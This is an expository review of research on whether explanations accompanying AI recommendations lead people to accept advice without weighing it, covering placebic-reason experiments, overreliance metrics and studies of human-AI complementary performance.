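# AI explanations as a sign of accuracy: why people skim them, and what makes people think harder

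## Why people may read an explanation as a sign that the AI is right

Explainable artificial intelligence is the practice of giving people a reason along with an AI system's recommendation, which may be an answer, a prediction or an action. The explanation is anything on the screen that serves as that reason, such as highlighted words, a list of features or a written argument. Experimenters have often found that people accept more recommendations, including wrong ones, when explanations come with them. Much of the research on the subject is about why this happens, and in particular whether people weigh the content of an explanation or take its mere presence as a sign that the recommendation is right.

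In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), participants look at a photograph of a meal and have to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tastes similar. Next to the photograph are a list of the ingredients the AI has recognised and four possible substitutes, each with an estimate of the carbohydrates saved and of how close the flavour is. Suppose the plate holds rice and lentils, but the list includes only the lentils. The AI then wrongly proposes replacing the lentils, and a participant who compares the list with the photograph can see that the AI missed the rice.

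The hope behind explainable AI is that people will spot a bad answer when they see the bad reason for it. This works only if people evaluate the explanation for each new recommendation, and Buçinca and colleagues think they probably don't. Evaluating every explanation takes effort, which people tend to avoid, so they form a general view of how competent the AI is and use that to decide whether to follow it.

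### Acceptance, accuracy and discrimination

*From Text to Trust* (2025) measures overreliance as the share of wrong recommendations that a person accepts, and underreliance as the share of right ones that the person rejects. Discrimination is the acceptance rate for right recommendations minus the rate for wrong ones. A person who accepts 90% of each has a discrimination of zero, even if the final results look good.

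In a task with only two possible answers, anyone who rejects a wrong recommendation ends up with the right answer. If p is the AI's accuracy, the person's accuracy is therefore

accuracy = p × (acceptance of right advice) + (1 − p) × (1 − acceptance of wrong advice)

Suppose an explanation raises acceptance of right advice from 85% to 90% and acceptance of wrong advice from 50% to 60%. If the AI is right 80% of the time, and people who reject wrong advice decide correctly, the explanation raises their accuracy from 78% (0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.50) to 80% (0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.40). If the AI is right only half the time, the same change in behaviour lowers their accuracy from 67.5% to 65%.

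| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of right advice | 85% | 90% |
| Acceptance of wrong advice | 50% | 60% |
| Discrimination | 35 points | 30 points |
| Accuracy when p = 0.8 | 78% | 80% |
| Accuracy when p = 0.5 | 67.5% | 65% |

The explanation adds more right answers than wrong ones only when the AI is right more than two thirds of the time. In every case, people get worse at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, so a rise in accuracy can hide less careful use. In the favourable case, people reach 80% with the explanation, the same score they would have got by accepting every answer without looking.

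When an AI is right more than half the time, accepting more of its advice is enough to raise a person's accuracy. Suppose the AI is again right 80% of the time, and someone who cannot tell right advice from wrong accepts half of it at random. That person scores 50%. Accepting 90% at random raises the score to 74%, though the person is no better at spotting errors. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) warns that two interventions can look equally effective even when one leads people to override the AI more often and the other less often.

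The overall acceptance rate doesn't show on its own how accurate people's decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right 66.7% of the time and people who accept 66.7% of its recommendations. These people's decisions are 100% accurate if they accept only the right recommendations, but 33.3% accurate if every recommendation they reject is right.

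Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, distinguish between following an AI too often or too rarely and following it in the wrong cases. They take the cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's and measure how often the person goes with the AI. Then they imagine an ideal decision-maker who goes with the AI equally often, but in the cases where it has the greatest advantage. The gap between the person's score and this ideal score is the loss from following the AI in the wrong cases. The gap between the ideal score and the best score attainable at any level of acceptance is the loss from following it too often or too rarely. They applied the method to an experiment by Lai and Tan, in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Some participants saw the AI's answer with a heatmap, which colours the words in the review, and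 others saw it with a figure for the AI's accuracy. The two groups lost about the same amount from following the AI too often or too rarely, but the group with the accuracy figure lost less from following it in the wrong cases.

Studies measure reliance on AI in different ways. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, ten of which used the simple counts of overreliance and underreliance above. Ten others counted only cases where the person's first answer was right and the AI's advice was wrong, or the reverse, since a person who had already reached the AI's answer alone may not be relying on it. This is reasonable, but it requires the experimenter to collect a first answer before showing the advice. Asking people to answer first is also one of the remedies for overreliance, so the measurement may change the behaviour.

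### When people weigh reasons and when they use shortcuts

The usual starting point is dual-process theory from cognitive psychology, which distinguishes two kinds of thinking. System 1 is fast and automatic and relies on heuristics, or mental shortcuts. System 2 is slow, deliberate and effortful. The presence or length of an explanation can act as a heuristic cue, a surface feature that people use to judge whether an answer is right. Analytic processing means working through the content. Using shortcuts is not a defect in this theory. Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues (2020), in *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, describe expertise as largely the ability to recognise at once patterns that a doctor once had to reason through. They also note that System 2 thinking produces errors of its own and fails to catch some of those from System 1.

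*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, describes when people think carefully about the arguments in a message, which it calls "elaboration". This depends on motivation and ability. People are more motivated when the issue affects them, and less able when they are distracted or know little about the topic. When motivation and ability are both high, people take the central route and judge the arguments on their merits. When either is low, they take the peripheral route and rely on cues such as the source's expertise or the number of arguments. The two routes are ends of a continuum, and the model predicts that opinions formed by the central route last longer and withstand counterarguments better.

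Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested the idea on 145 students at the University of Missouri. The students heard a recording in favour of a compulsory final exam in every student's main subject. Half learned that the exam might be introduced the next year, and half that it might be introduced in ten years, long after they had left. Some heard eight strong arguments, with statistics, and others heard eight weak ones, such as a story about a friend of the author's who took such an exam and now had a prestigious academic post. The supposed source was either a class at a local high school or a national commission under a Princeton professor. When the exam might affect them, the students' opinions depended mainly on the quality of the arguments. When it would not affect them, the source's expertise mattered more, and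 its effect was significant only in this group.

Chaiken (1980) had found that highly involved people changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and took this as evidence that they were processing the message systematically. Petty and colleagues objected that the number of arguments alone could persuade a listener who had not thought about them, so they kept the number at eight in their own experiment. The same objection applies to AI: if people trust a long explanation more than a short one, that alone does not show that they thought about either.

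According to the model, the same feature of a message can serve as an argument or a cue, or it can change how much people think. An AI's explanation could do any of the three. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) argued for a single route instead of two separate ones, in which cues and arguments are both evidence that people weigh with more or less effort. This dispute matters less than it might seem for the experiments on AI, because on either view people can give weight to the fact that a reason was given and little weight to its content.

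People also differ in how much they enjoy thinking hard, a trait psychologists call Need for Cognition and measure by questionnaire. In the elaboration likelihood model, it is one source of motivation. A person who scores high should be more likely to work through an explanation, but the score describes a general tendency. In *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, Kubsch (2026) separates such traits from what he calls vigilance, which is evaluating a particular claim from a particular source at a particular moment, and he points out that a questionnaire cannot record a check that the reader never made.

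If people skip the analysis because nothing prompts it, a designer can try to prompt it with a cognitive forcing function, a step at the moment of decision that interrupts the quick response and makes the person think. The idea comes from medicine, where many diagnostic errors come from bias and from putting the facts together too quickly, rather than from missing knowledge. Hartigan and colleagues describe a diabetic patient with a warm, red, painful leg, which fits the familiar pattern of a skin infection. A careful history might reveal recent surgery and oral contraceptive use, which should make the doctor consider a blood clot. Forcing functions for such cases include checklists, a "time-out" before the diagnosis becomes final, and a requirement to rule out an alternative.

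Forcing functions have a mixed record in medicine. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies in which forcing functions improved diagnosis more than teaching clinicians about bias did, and they drew on this research to design three of their own for AI recommendations. Hartigan and colleagues review less encouraging results. A mnemonic checklist helped medical students with written cases, but training in forcing strategies did not reduce students' errors in another trial, and telling trainee doctors to slow down made them slower without making them more accurate. Some of these disappointing trials relied on clinicians to remember the strategy and apply it themselves. A step built into software does not, so the medical results are only a rough guide to how forcing functions work with AI.

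### Five readings of the same result

Studies often find that people are more likely to accept an AI's answer when it comes with an explanation, but this doesn't always happen. *From Text to Trust* reports no significant change in accuracy, overreliance or underreliance when people predicting incomes or reoffending also saw an analysis written by a language model. When acceptance does rise, there are at least five possible reasons.

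1. Presence works as a cue. People notice that there is a reason and count this in the answer's favour without weighing the reason.
2. The content persuades. People work through the reason and find it convincing, sometimes when they should not.
3. The recommendation anchors judgement. People start from the AI's answer and do not move far enough away from it, whatever comes with it.
4. People make a reasonable inference. They suppose that a system able to explain itself is generally a better system, and with the evidence they have this may be a sensible guess.
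5. Checking costs too much. People could find the error, but the time and effort would outweigh what they stand to gain.

Making people think harder should help if they take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is right. It may have no effect, or even do harm, if they already think about the explanation and are convinced by a bad argument.

The most direct test of the first reading is to keep the form of an explanation but remove its content. If an empty or random explanation raises acceptance as much as a real one, persuasion by content cannot be the cause. According to Guo and colleagues' account of the hotel-review experiment, people accepted the AI's answer more often with a random heatmap than with no explanation, and more often still with a real heatmap. So the presence of a heatmap seems to have raised acceptance, and real content seems to have raised it further.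 Another test, used in the exam study, keeps the explanation's length fixed and varies its quality. People who weigh the content should accept the AI's answer less often when the reason is poor.

Asking people how well they understood is a weaker test of whether an explanation's content persuaded them. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found, with 128 participants, that written explanations of AI visualisations raised ratings of trust, and that people's greater feeling of understanding statistically accounted for nearly all of this effect. The content may have persuaded them, but they may also have taken the explanation as a cue that the AI was right, since a fluent paragraph can make people feel they understand it when they have barely taken it in.

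People who trust an AI more because it gives an empty explanation may be responding out of habit, or they may be reasonably inferring that a system able to explain itself is a better one. Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, describe an "explainability heuristic", by which people associate being explainable with being capable and do not consider the content. They class this heuristic as unfounded, though they accept that others are well founded, and they recommend signals that are expensive to produce because these are harder to fake. If only a competent developer could supply an explanation, its presence alone would be informative. Fluent text from a language model is a poor signal because, as Kubsch notes, it reads as trustworthy whether or not it is. He also holds that trust should be judged against the evidence a reader has, so accepting a wrong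 answer is not in itself a sign of carelessness. If people learned that good and bad systems explain themselves equally well, those who were making an inference should stop giving credit for explanations, while those responding out of habit should continue.

The comparison group matters most when testing for anchoring. If one group sees an explained recommendation and the other sees no AI, the recommendation alone could cause the difference. If both groups see the recommendation and only one sees an explanation, simple anchoring cannot account for the difference, because both groups have the same anchor. Experimenters can also change when the recommendation appears. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a study by Fogliato and others in which people judged whether defendants would be rearrested. Some saw the AI's recommendation with the question, and others gave their own estimate first and then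 revised it. The original study found no clear difference in accuracy, which counts against strong anchoring. This evidence is not decisive, because the best attainable scores differed between the two groups and people who answer first may anchor on their own answer instead.

Another option is to withhold the AI's answer and show only the material behind it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) did this in a fact-checking task, using claims on which the AI was not very confident. Where the AI's hidden judgement was right, seeing its evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. Where it was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without, which is not a reliable difference. No other presentation helped when the AI was right without hurting when it was wrong. Anchoring on the AI's verdict would produce this pattern, but so would persuasion, since bare evidence comes without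 an argument for the wrong verdict. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which people who saw an AI's conclusion and agreed with it looked less closely at its reasoning.

The idea that checking takes too much effort explains why explanations fail to reduce overreliance, but unlike the other four readings, it doesn't by itself explain why acceptance should go up when an explanation appears. It has to be combined with one of the others, such as the idea that people fall back on a cue when a proper check is too much work. Raees and Papangelis describe research in which people weigh the benefit of thinking harder against the effort it takes, and rely less blindly on the AI when a mistake would matter, as with an email to a boss, than when little is at stake, as with judging the mood of a tweet. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026)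 found that people who used the underlying evidence in their decisions reported relying less on the AI, while those who used its explanations reported relying on it more. This is a correlation, and people may have looked for the evidence because they already distrusted the system.

People may rely too much on AI because checking its answers takes effort, or because they treat an explanation as a sign that the AI is right. Raising the stakes can't separate these two causes, because a bonus gives people a reason both to make the effort and to stop relying on the sign. A better experiment keeps the stakes and the recommendation fixed and changes only how long the check takes. Effort is part of the problem if overreliance falls as the check gets shorter, but not if people keep accepting answers they could refute at a glance.

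## Explanations that say nothing: the photocopier and the nutrition app

If people respond to a reason simply because one is given, an empty reason should work about as well as a real one. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, tested this on requests between strangers, long before researchers tried it with AI. They called a sentence "placebic" if it has the form of a reason but adds no information, just as a placebo looks like a medicine but contains no drug.

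### The photocopier

The experiment took place at a photocopier in the Graduate Center of the City University of New York. When someone was about to pay for copies, an experimenter said they had 5 or 20 pages and asked to go first. The experimenter gave either no reason, an empty reason ("because I have to make copies"), or a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more.

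| Agreed to the request | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% (9 of 15) | 93% (14 of 15) | 94% (15 of 16) |
| Large favour | 24% (6 of 25) | 24% (6 of 25) | 42% (10 of 24) |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people were following a script: if someone asks for a favour and gives a reason, you agree. Checking whether the reason makes sense has little point when the favour is small. People had more cause to listen when the favour was large, and then the empty reason did no better than no reason at all.

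These results are weaker than they look from the percentages. With the small favour, only five more people agreed after hearing the empty reason than after hearing no reason. The published test compared both groups that heard a reason with the group that heard none. Comparing the empty reason directly with no reason (14 out of 15 against 9 out of 15), using Fisher's exact test, gives a p-value of about 0.08. With the large favour, the advantage of the real reason was not statistically significant. The paper also reports no significant interaction between the type of reason and the size of the favour, and without one it is hard to be confident that the empty reason works for small favours but not for large ones. One of the two experimenters, who ran half the sessions, knew the hypothesis.

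In a second experiment, Langer and colleagues tested whether people also respond to form in writing. They mailed a pointless five-question survey to 40 doctors and 40 people from the Manhattan phone book. Some cover letters followed what they considered a familiar pattern, such as a polite request with a signature, and others broke it, such as a polite request without one. Among the doctors, 55% returned the survey when the letter followed the pattern and 32% when it didn't. Among the people from the phone book, the figures were 20% and 37%. The researchers suggested that this group was used to other kinds of letter, but they came up with this explanation only after seeing the results.

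Later experiments at photocopiers suggest that people listen to the reason. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) reports that, in an experiment with 82 people, fewer agreed when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than "because I feel really sick". Both have the form of a reason, so people must have taken in the content. Two further experiments, with 42 and 96 people, failed to replicate the 1978 results, and reasons like "I don't want to wait" got less agreement than the original requests. This doesn't rule out an effect of empty reasons, because a selfish reason is different from an empty one. People may accept a reason that sounds normal and still react to one that sounds rude.

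Letting a stranger use a photocopier is also very different from believing an AI. Someone can grant a favour without concluding that anything is true. They may do it out of politeness, or because they assume that a person who bothers to give a reason has some need to go first.

### The nutrition app

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to AI in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, which they believed was the first study of its kind. They invited 30 people with a background in IT to a lab in Munich and gave them a phone app that recommended meals. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw empty ones and ten saw real ones. The app simulated an AI, using recommendations the researchers had scripted.

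Participants had to plan a diet for their mother, who in this scenario was a 47-year-old nurse who wanted to lose 4 to 6 kg in three months. Salad was her least favorite food, and she preferred to eat something else as long as this did not affect the result too much. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives.

The version with empty explanations asked for the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The version with real explanations explained how it would use them to calculate her calorie and nutrient needs and create a plan. When recommending meals, both versions told users they would get the best result by following the recommendation. The empty version's reason was "since it was calculated by the algorithm", while the real version cited the calories and nutritional values calculated from the mother's details and showed how certain the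 system was.

Afterwards, the participants rated statements on a five-point scale. The table shows how many of the ten people in each group agreed or strongly agreed, and how many chose the salad.

| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm provides truthful information | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| The information is believable | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| The app and its algorithm are trustworthy | 3 | 8 | 9 |
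| The algorithm helps me achieve my goals | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| I trust the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| I have understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the recommended salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The empty explanations had nearly the same effect as the real ones on most of these ratings. More people felt they had understood the data processing after empty explanations than after real ones. Real content may still have increased trust, since six people strongly agreed that they trusted the algorithm after real explanations, compared with three after empty ones.

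All ten people who saw no explanation said they avoided the salad because the mother disliked it. The four who chose it after an empty explanation said they wanted the best possible result for her and gave the algorithm's recommendation more weight than her tastes. Of the other six in that group, three did not want to override her preferences, and three thought they had too little information to do so. The four who chose the salad after a real explanation cited the system's high certainty. Five others in that group also noticed the high certainty but thought the salad's advantage over the alternatives was too small to matter.

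The study is descriptive and too small to be conclusive. Eiband and colleagues ran no significance tests, and they note that their participants may not represent the general population.

People who chose the salad may also have been responding to the empty explanation's claim that the recommended meal would give the best result, rather than to the empty reason attached to it. The group without explanations presumably never saw this claim, and the accounts of those who chose the salad fit this reading. The salad was also not clearly a wrong choice, because the mother was willing to eat it if avoiding it would slow her progress too much. The experiment therefore measured acceptance and trust, but not overreliance.

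Eiband and colleagues recommended that future experiments compare real explanations with empty ones, not only with none. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, did this with 189 people who were learning when to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. In ten practice scenarios, each person chose a claiming age, and then the AI showed the best one. A third of the participants also read a useful explanation, a third read an empty one, and the rest read none. In a later test without help, the group given useful explanations made smaller errors than the group given empty ones, and earned larger bonuses than either of the other groups. Empty explanations gave no significant benefit over none, but people found them as satisfying as the useful ones. The experiment shows that satisfaction is a poor measure of what people learn from an explanation. It doesn't show whether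 empty explanations lead to overreliance, because the AI's answers were always right and nobody had to decide whether to accept them.

Shymanski and colleagues also summarise earlier studies, which had mixed results. Pias and others found that people agreed with an AI classifier much more when it gave an empty explanation than when it gave none. Bingjie Liu found that empty explanations increased trust when they seemed to come from a human, but not when they seemed to come from a machine.

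### Experiments in which trust did not rise

In *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, Ooge, Kato and Verbert tested an empty explanation with 37 pupils aged 13 to 18 on a maths website called Wiski. After each of five exercises, the site recommended three more. Twelve pupils read that it had chosen an exercise "because this is what Wiski's algorithm calculated". Twelve others saw how the exercise matched their level and how many attempts they would probably need, and thirteen saw no explanation. The real explanation increased a combined trust score, but the empty one made no significant difference to any rating. Ooge and colleagues report that most of the pupils noticed it was meaningless, although one reasoned that the algorithm had recommended the exercise, "thus I trust the algorithm".

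The pupils' behaviour was closer to what one would expect from the photocopier study. Those given the empty explanation accepted more recommendations than those given none (p = 0.039). If one pupil were picked at random from each group, the pupil with the empty explanation would have accepted more about 73% of the time. One possible reason is that pupils without an explanation looked for one. They could return to a list of exercises labelled by difficulty, and Ooge and colleagues suggest that these labels may have served as a kind of explanation.

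A clearly bad explanation can lower people's opinion of an AI. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed 60 students 40 pictures of cats and dogs, each with a label from a simulated AI that was right either 95% or 70% of the time. Some students also saw boxes around the parts of the picture that had supposedly led to the label. The boxes marked telling features such as eyes, ears and paws for one group, and background trees or plain patches of fur for another. The students then predicted whether the AI would label each of 50 new pictures correctly, and estimated its accuracy as a percentage.

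By both measures, students who saw meaningless boxes underestimated the system's accuracy compared with students who saw no boxes, even though its labels were right equally often. Sensible boxes did not raise estimates above those of students who saw no boxes. The presence of an explanation was therefore not enough to make the system seem more accurate.

Unlike the empty sentences in the nutrition app, the meaningless boxes do give information. A box around a tree suggests that the system used the tree to identify a dog, which is a reason to doubt the system. The students could hardly ignore the boxes, because they had to rate how well the boxes explained each label, a task that people using an ordinary app don't have. The students also didn't need an explanation to judge whether a label was right, since anyone can tell a cat from a dog.

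How much people say they trust a system can differ from how often they follow it. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found that explanations never increased the trust people reported, and reduced it for the most accurate classifier. People reported similar trust in this classifier whether its explanations were truthful or random, but they followed it more often when the explanations were truthful.

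In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) tested "bogus" explanations, which sound plausible but have nothing to do with how the system works. They asked 80 people to decide whether ten old songs had come first or last in the Eurovision Song Contest. The participants read the lyrics, heard a 20-second clip and gave their own answers. They then saw a simulated AI's predictions, which were right only half the time, and could change their answers. Half of the participants also saw an explanation for each prediction, written by ChatGPT, which the researchers had told to treat a randomly chosen line of the lyrics as the main reason.

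Of the 40 people who saw explanations, 7 switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with 10 of the 40 who saw none. This difference is small and not statistically significant, so it is not good evidence that bogus explanations put people off. When the AI disagreed with them, people in both groups switched 8% of the time on average. Those who saw explanations reported slightly more trust in the AI, but this difference was not significant either, and only 31 people filled in that questionnaire.

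The study's design probably limited how much the explanations could matter. Spillner and colleagues point out that people may have become attached to their first answers, and so few switched that even a real effect would have been hard to detect. Participants do not seem to have seen through the explanations. Some praised the singer's delivery, although the AI supposedly had only the lyrics, title, artist and country to go on, and no participant remarked on this.

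### Two experiments from 2026

Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, showed 270 American Reddit users a post about COVID-19 vaccines with an AI assistant beside it. The assistant summarised the post and, for some users, also added topic tags and a fact-check. For 138 of the users, a panel headed "Why this analysis" gave a brief reason for the output, and 104 of them (75.4%) later recalled that the assistant had given a reason. The panel had almost no effect on how intelligent people thought the assistant was (standardised effect −0.018, p = 0.77). People who had the panel rated the assistant as slightly more concerned with their interests, but this difference was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

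This result counts against the idea that any visible reason makes an AI seem more capable. A quarter of the users overlooked the panel, but a large effect on the rest would still have shown up in the average. But the users had no recommendation to accept or reject, so the reason could still have an effect on behaviour like the one on the maths website, where pupils accepted more recommendations without reporting more trust. Mao and colleagues also did not ask whether people found the reason useful.

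Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, measured what people did with wrong advice. They gave 218 people the CVs of six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk, along with an AI's estimate of how suitable each applicant was. Three of the estimates were accurate and three were 40% too low. About half of the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five features, such as the applicant's final grade and English skills, affected the estimate. When an estimate was too low, the bars were too. One chart counted English skills against an applicant whose CV showed fluent English, so a careful reader could have spotted the mistake.

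Participants noticed that something was wrong with the low estimates. They rated these estimates as less expected than the accurate ones, and their own ratings differed from the low estimates by 27 points on average, compared with 15 points for the accurate ones. But people who saw the chart stayed closer to the low estimates than people who didn't. When the estimates were accurate, the chart made no significant difference to how close people stayed. It also made people feel they understood the algorithm better, but didn't increase the trust they reported.

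Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that the availability of an explanation may have mattered more than its content. Their experiment cannot confirm this, because it had no group with an empty explanation. People may instead have read the bars, which supported the wrong estimates, and found them convincing. Both groups saw the same estimates, so anchoring on the number alone does not account for the difference. The researchers had expected explanations to help people detect errors, but an exploratory analysis found the opposite, which makes replication more important.

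In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) included a control with uninformative text and concluded that the presence of text, rather than its content, raised confidence in judgements about energy forecasts. But the judges were language models standing in for human readers, so this is at best indirect evidence about people.

### When the presence of a reason is enough

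The presence of an explanation seems most likely to work as a cue when little is at stake and the content is not obviously odd. The participants in the nutrition study were choosing lunch for an imaginary person, and the pupils risked only an unsuitable exercise. A phrase such as "calculated by the algorithm" gives people nothing to disagree with. The role of stakes is less certain than that of content, because the evidence for it comes mainly from the photocopier study. None of these AI experiments compared small stakes with large ones, though Eiband and colleagues proposed testing high-risk decisions such as those in medicine.

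An explanation loses its effect when people read it and can see that the reason is bad. Nobody needs expertise to know that a tree is not evidence of a dog, or that not wanting to wait is a poor excuse for jumping a queue. People were much less likely to notice a flaw when finding it required comparing the explanation with something else, such as an applicant's CV or a description of the AI's data. Fluent explanations from a language model are more likely to have flaws of this kind than to be obviously absurd.

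A better test of the cue would pair empty but unremarkable explanations with recommendations that are sometimes wrong, and record whether people follow the recommendations. The nutrition app and the maths website gave empty explanations but no clearly wrong recommendations, and the hiring experiment, which did include wrong recommendations, had no empty explanations.

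## Explained advice on reviews and law-school questions

By 2021, several experiments had found that people decide more accurately when an AI explains its recommendations. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in each experiment was more accurate than the people using it, who would have scored even higher by copying its answers. The table shows three of these experiments.

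| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with an AI that explains itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Predicting incomes | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging the fat content of food | 46% | 75% | 74% |

The AI in these experiments was much more accurate than its users, so people could raise their scores by agreeing with it more often, even if they ignored its reasons. We therefore cannot tell from these experiments whether people understood its reasons or agreed blindly. The AI also left them few mistakes to correct.

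Bansal and colleagues proposed a stricter test, which they called complementary performance, where a person working with an AI should be more accurate than either alone. Always copying the AI fails this test because it only matches the AI's accuracy. To beat the AI, people have to reject some of its wrong answers without rejecting too many right ones.

Complementary performance is uncommon. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 74 studies from an earlier review, which found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Studies with explanations tended to have better results if people were also given feedback on the right answers as they went along. But no study in the review directly compared feedback with no feedback, and more than a third of the results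 with feedback came from Bansal and colleagues' experiment.

### An AI about as good as its users

For that experiment, Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people online and gave each person one of three tasks. Some judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative, and others did the same for book reviews. The rest answered multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, which require logical reasoning but no knowledge of law. Each condition had about 100 people.

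In pilot studies, people working alone were right on 87% of beer reviews, 85% of book reviews and 67% of LSAT questions. The researchers then chose items on which their AI was about as accurate. It was right on 84% of the 50 reviews in each review task and 65% of the 20 LSAT questions, so it made eight errors in each set of reviews and seven on the LSAT.

The AI, called Marvin, marked its recommended answer and gave its confidence as a percentage. One group saw only this, and another worked without the AI. The remaining groups saw the recommendation, the confidence figure and one of three kinds of explanation:

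- **Top answer:** reasons for the recommended answer only.
- **Top two answers:** reasons for the recommended answer and for the runner-up.
- **Adaptive:** reasons for the top two answers when the AI's confidence was low, and for the top answer alone when it was high.

The adaptive version was meant to work like an assistant who mentions doubts only when they have some. For reviews, the threshold was a confidence of about 89%, which split the 50 reviews in half. The low-confidence half contained seven of the AI's eight errors and 18 correct recommendations.

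Most explanations for reviews came from LIME, a method that estimates how much each word contributed to an AI's answer. The interface highlighted the most influential words in the review. In a second adaptive version, one of the researchers picked a short, convincing passage for each side, to see whether better explanations would help more.

The researchers found no automatic method that could explain LSAT answers sensibly, so they wrote all these explanations themselves. They took the reasons for the right answers from a test-preparation book, shortening them to at most two sentences, and made up arguments for the wrong answers in the same style.

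People learned after each item whether they were right, and their pay depended on their accuracy. Each correct review earned $0.05, with a bonus of $0.50 for scoring above 90% or $1.00 for scoring above 95%. Someone who copied the AI would have earned $2.10 for 42 right answers and no bonus, while someone with 48 right answers would have earned $3.40. The LSAT pay scheme did less to discourage copying, because it paid bonuses for reaching 30%, 50% and 85% accuracy, and someone who copied the AI would have missed only the highest bonus.

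### More agreement, but no more accuracy

On all three tasks, people working with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, even without explanations. On beer reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time and people working alone 82%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence figure reached 89%. Those who also saw an explanation of the top answer reached 88%, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.24). No kind of explanation made people significantly more accurate than the confidence figure alone on any of the tasks, and the passages chosen by a researcher did no better than the machine-made highlights.

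Explanations changed how people used the advice in a way these averages don't show. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, people who saw an explanation of the top answer were more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews, so a gain of one percentage point on those would offset a loss of about five points on the eight it got wrong.

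Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, explanations of the top answer raised accuracy by about 5% compared with showing only the AI's confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that these participants had learned to distrust the AI. Most people working alone judged these reviews correctly, so the AI's mistakes were easy to see. In a sample of written comments, 30% of participants in the book task said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% in the beer task and 11% in the LSAT task. One participant stopped taking the AI's advice after it gave two wrong answers.

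This account explains why people might rely on the AI less for books than for beer. It doesn't fully explain why explanations helped, because people shown only the confidence figure saw the same obvious mistakes and got the same feedback. The highlights may have shown some readers where the AI had gone wrong. The result may also be due to chance, since it depends on eight reviews and the paper reports no significance test for it. The losses on beer reviews and LSAT questions also come from only a few errors, though the same pattern appeared in a pilot study with beer reviews and a simpler AI.

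When the AI's confidence was low, adaptive explanations also gave the case for the other answer. This made people agree with the AI less often, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Being more suspicious is not much help in itself, because 18 of the 25 low-confidence recommendations for reviews were right. Someone who rejected more of them at random would have rejected more right answers than wrong ones. On the LSAT, a person who rejected a wrong answer also had to find the right one among the other three.

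People still liked some of these explanations. In the beer task, 70% of those who saw the researcher's adaptive explanations said the AI's help was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence.

### Two answers from a stronger AI

An AI that gets 65% on the LSAT is now far behind the best systems. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave six leading language models an official test from April 2025, and they scored between 92% and 100%. Researchers who want to study an AI that is wrong as often as its users now have to look for questions that are hard for AI.

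Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, did this with GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. They collected questions on subjects such as science, logic and reading comprehension, and kept those the model was least confident about. The model answered 46 of the 122 test questions correctly. People saw its two most likely answers with a brief explanation of each, as in the top-two condition of the earlier experiment.

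| Accuracy | Without AI | With two explained answers |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the AI got right | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 19.3% | 24.6% |
| All 122 questions | 28.4% | 38.3% |

The gain on questions the AI got wrong was not statistically significant. People adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Overall they were only slightly more accurate than the AI, which scored 37.7%. On some of the hardest questions, the right answer was the AI's second suggestion, and Xu and colleagues think people may have settled on the first and discounted the second.

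These results show that people can accept many wrong suggestions even when they see a second answer with its own reasons. They don't show what effect the explanations had, because no group saw the two answers without explanations. Only 46 people saw two answers.

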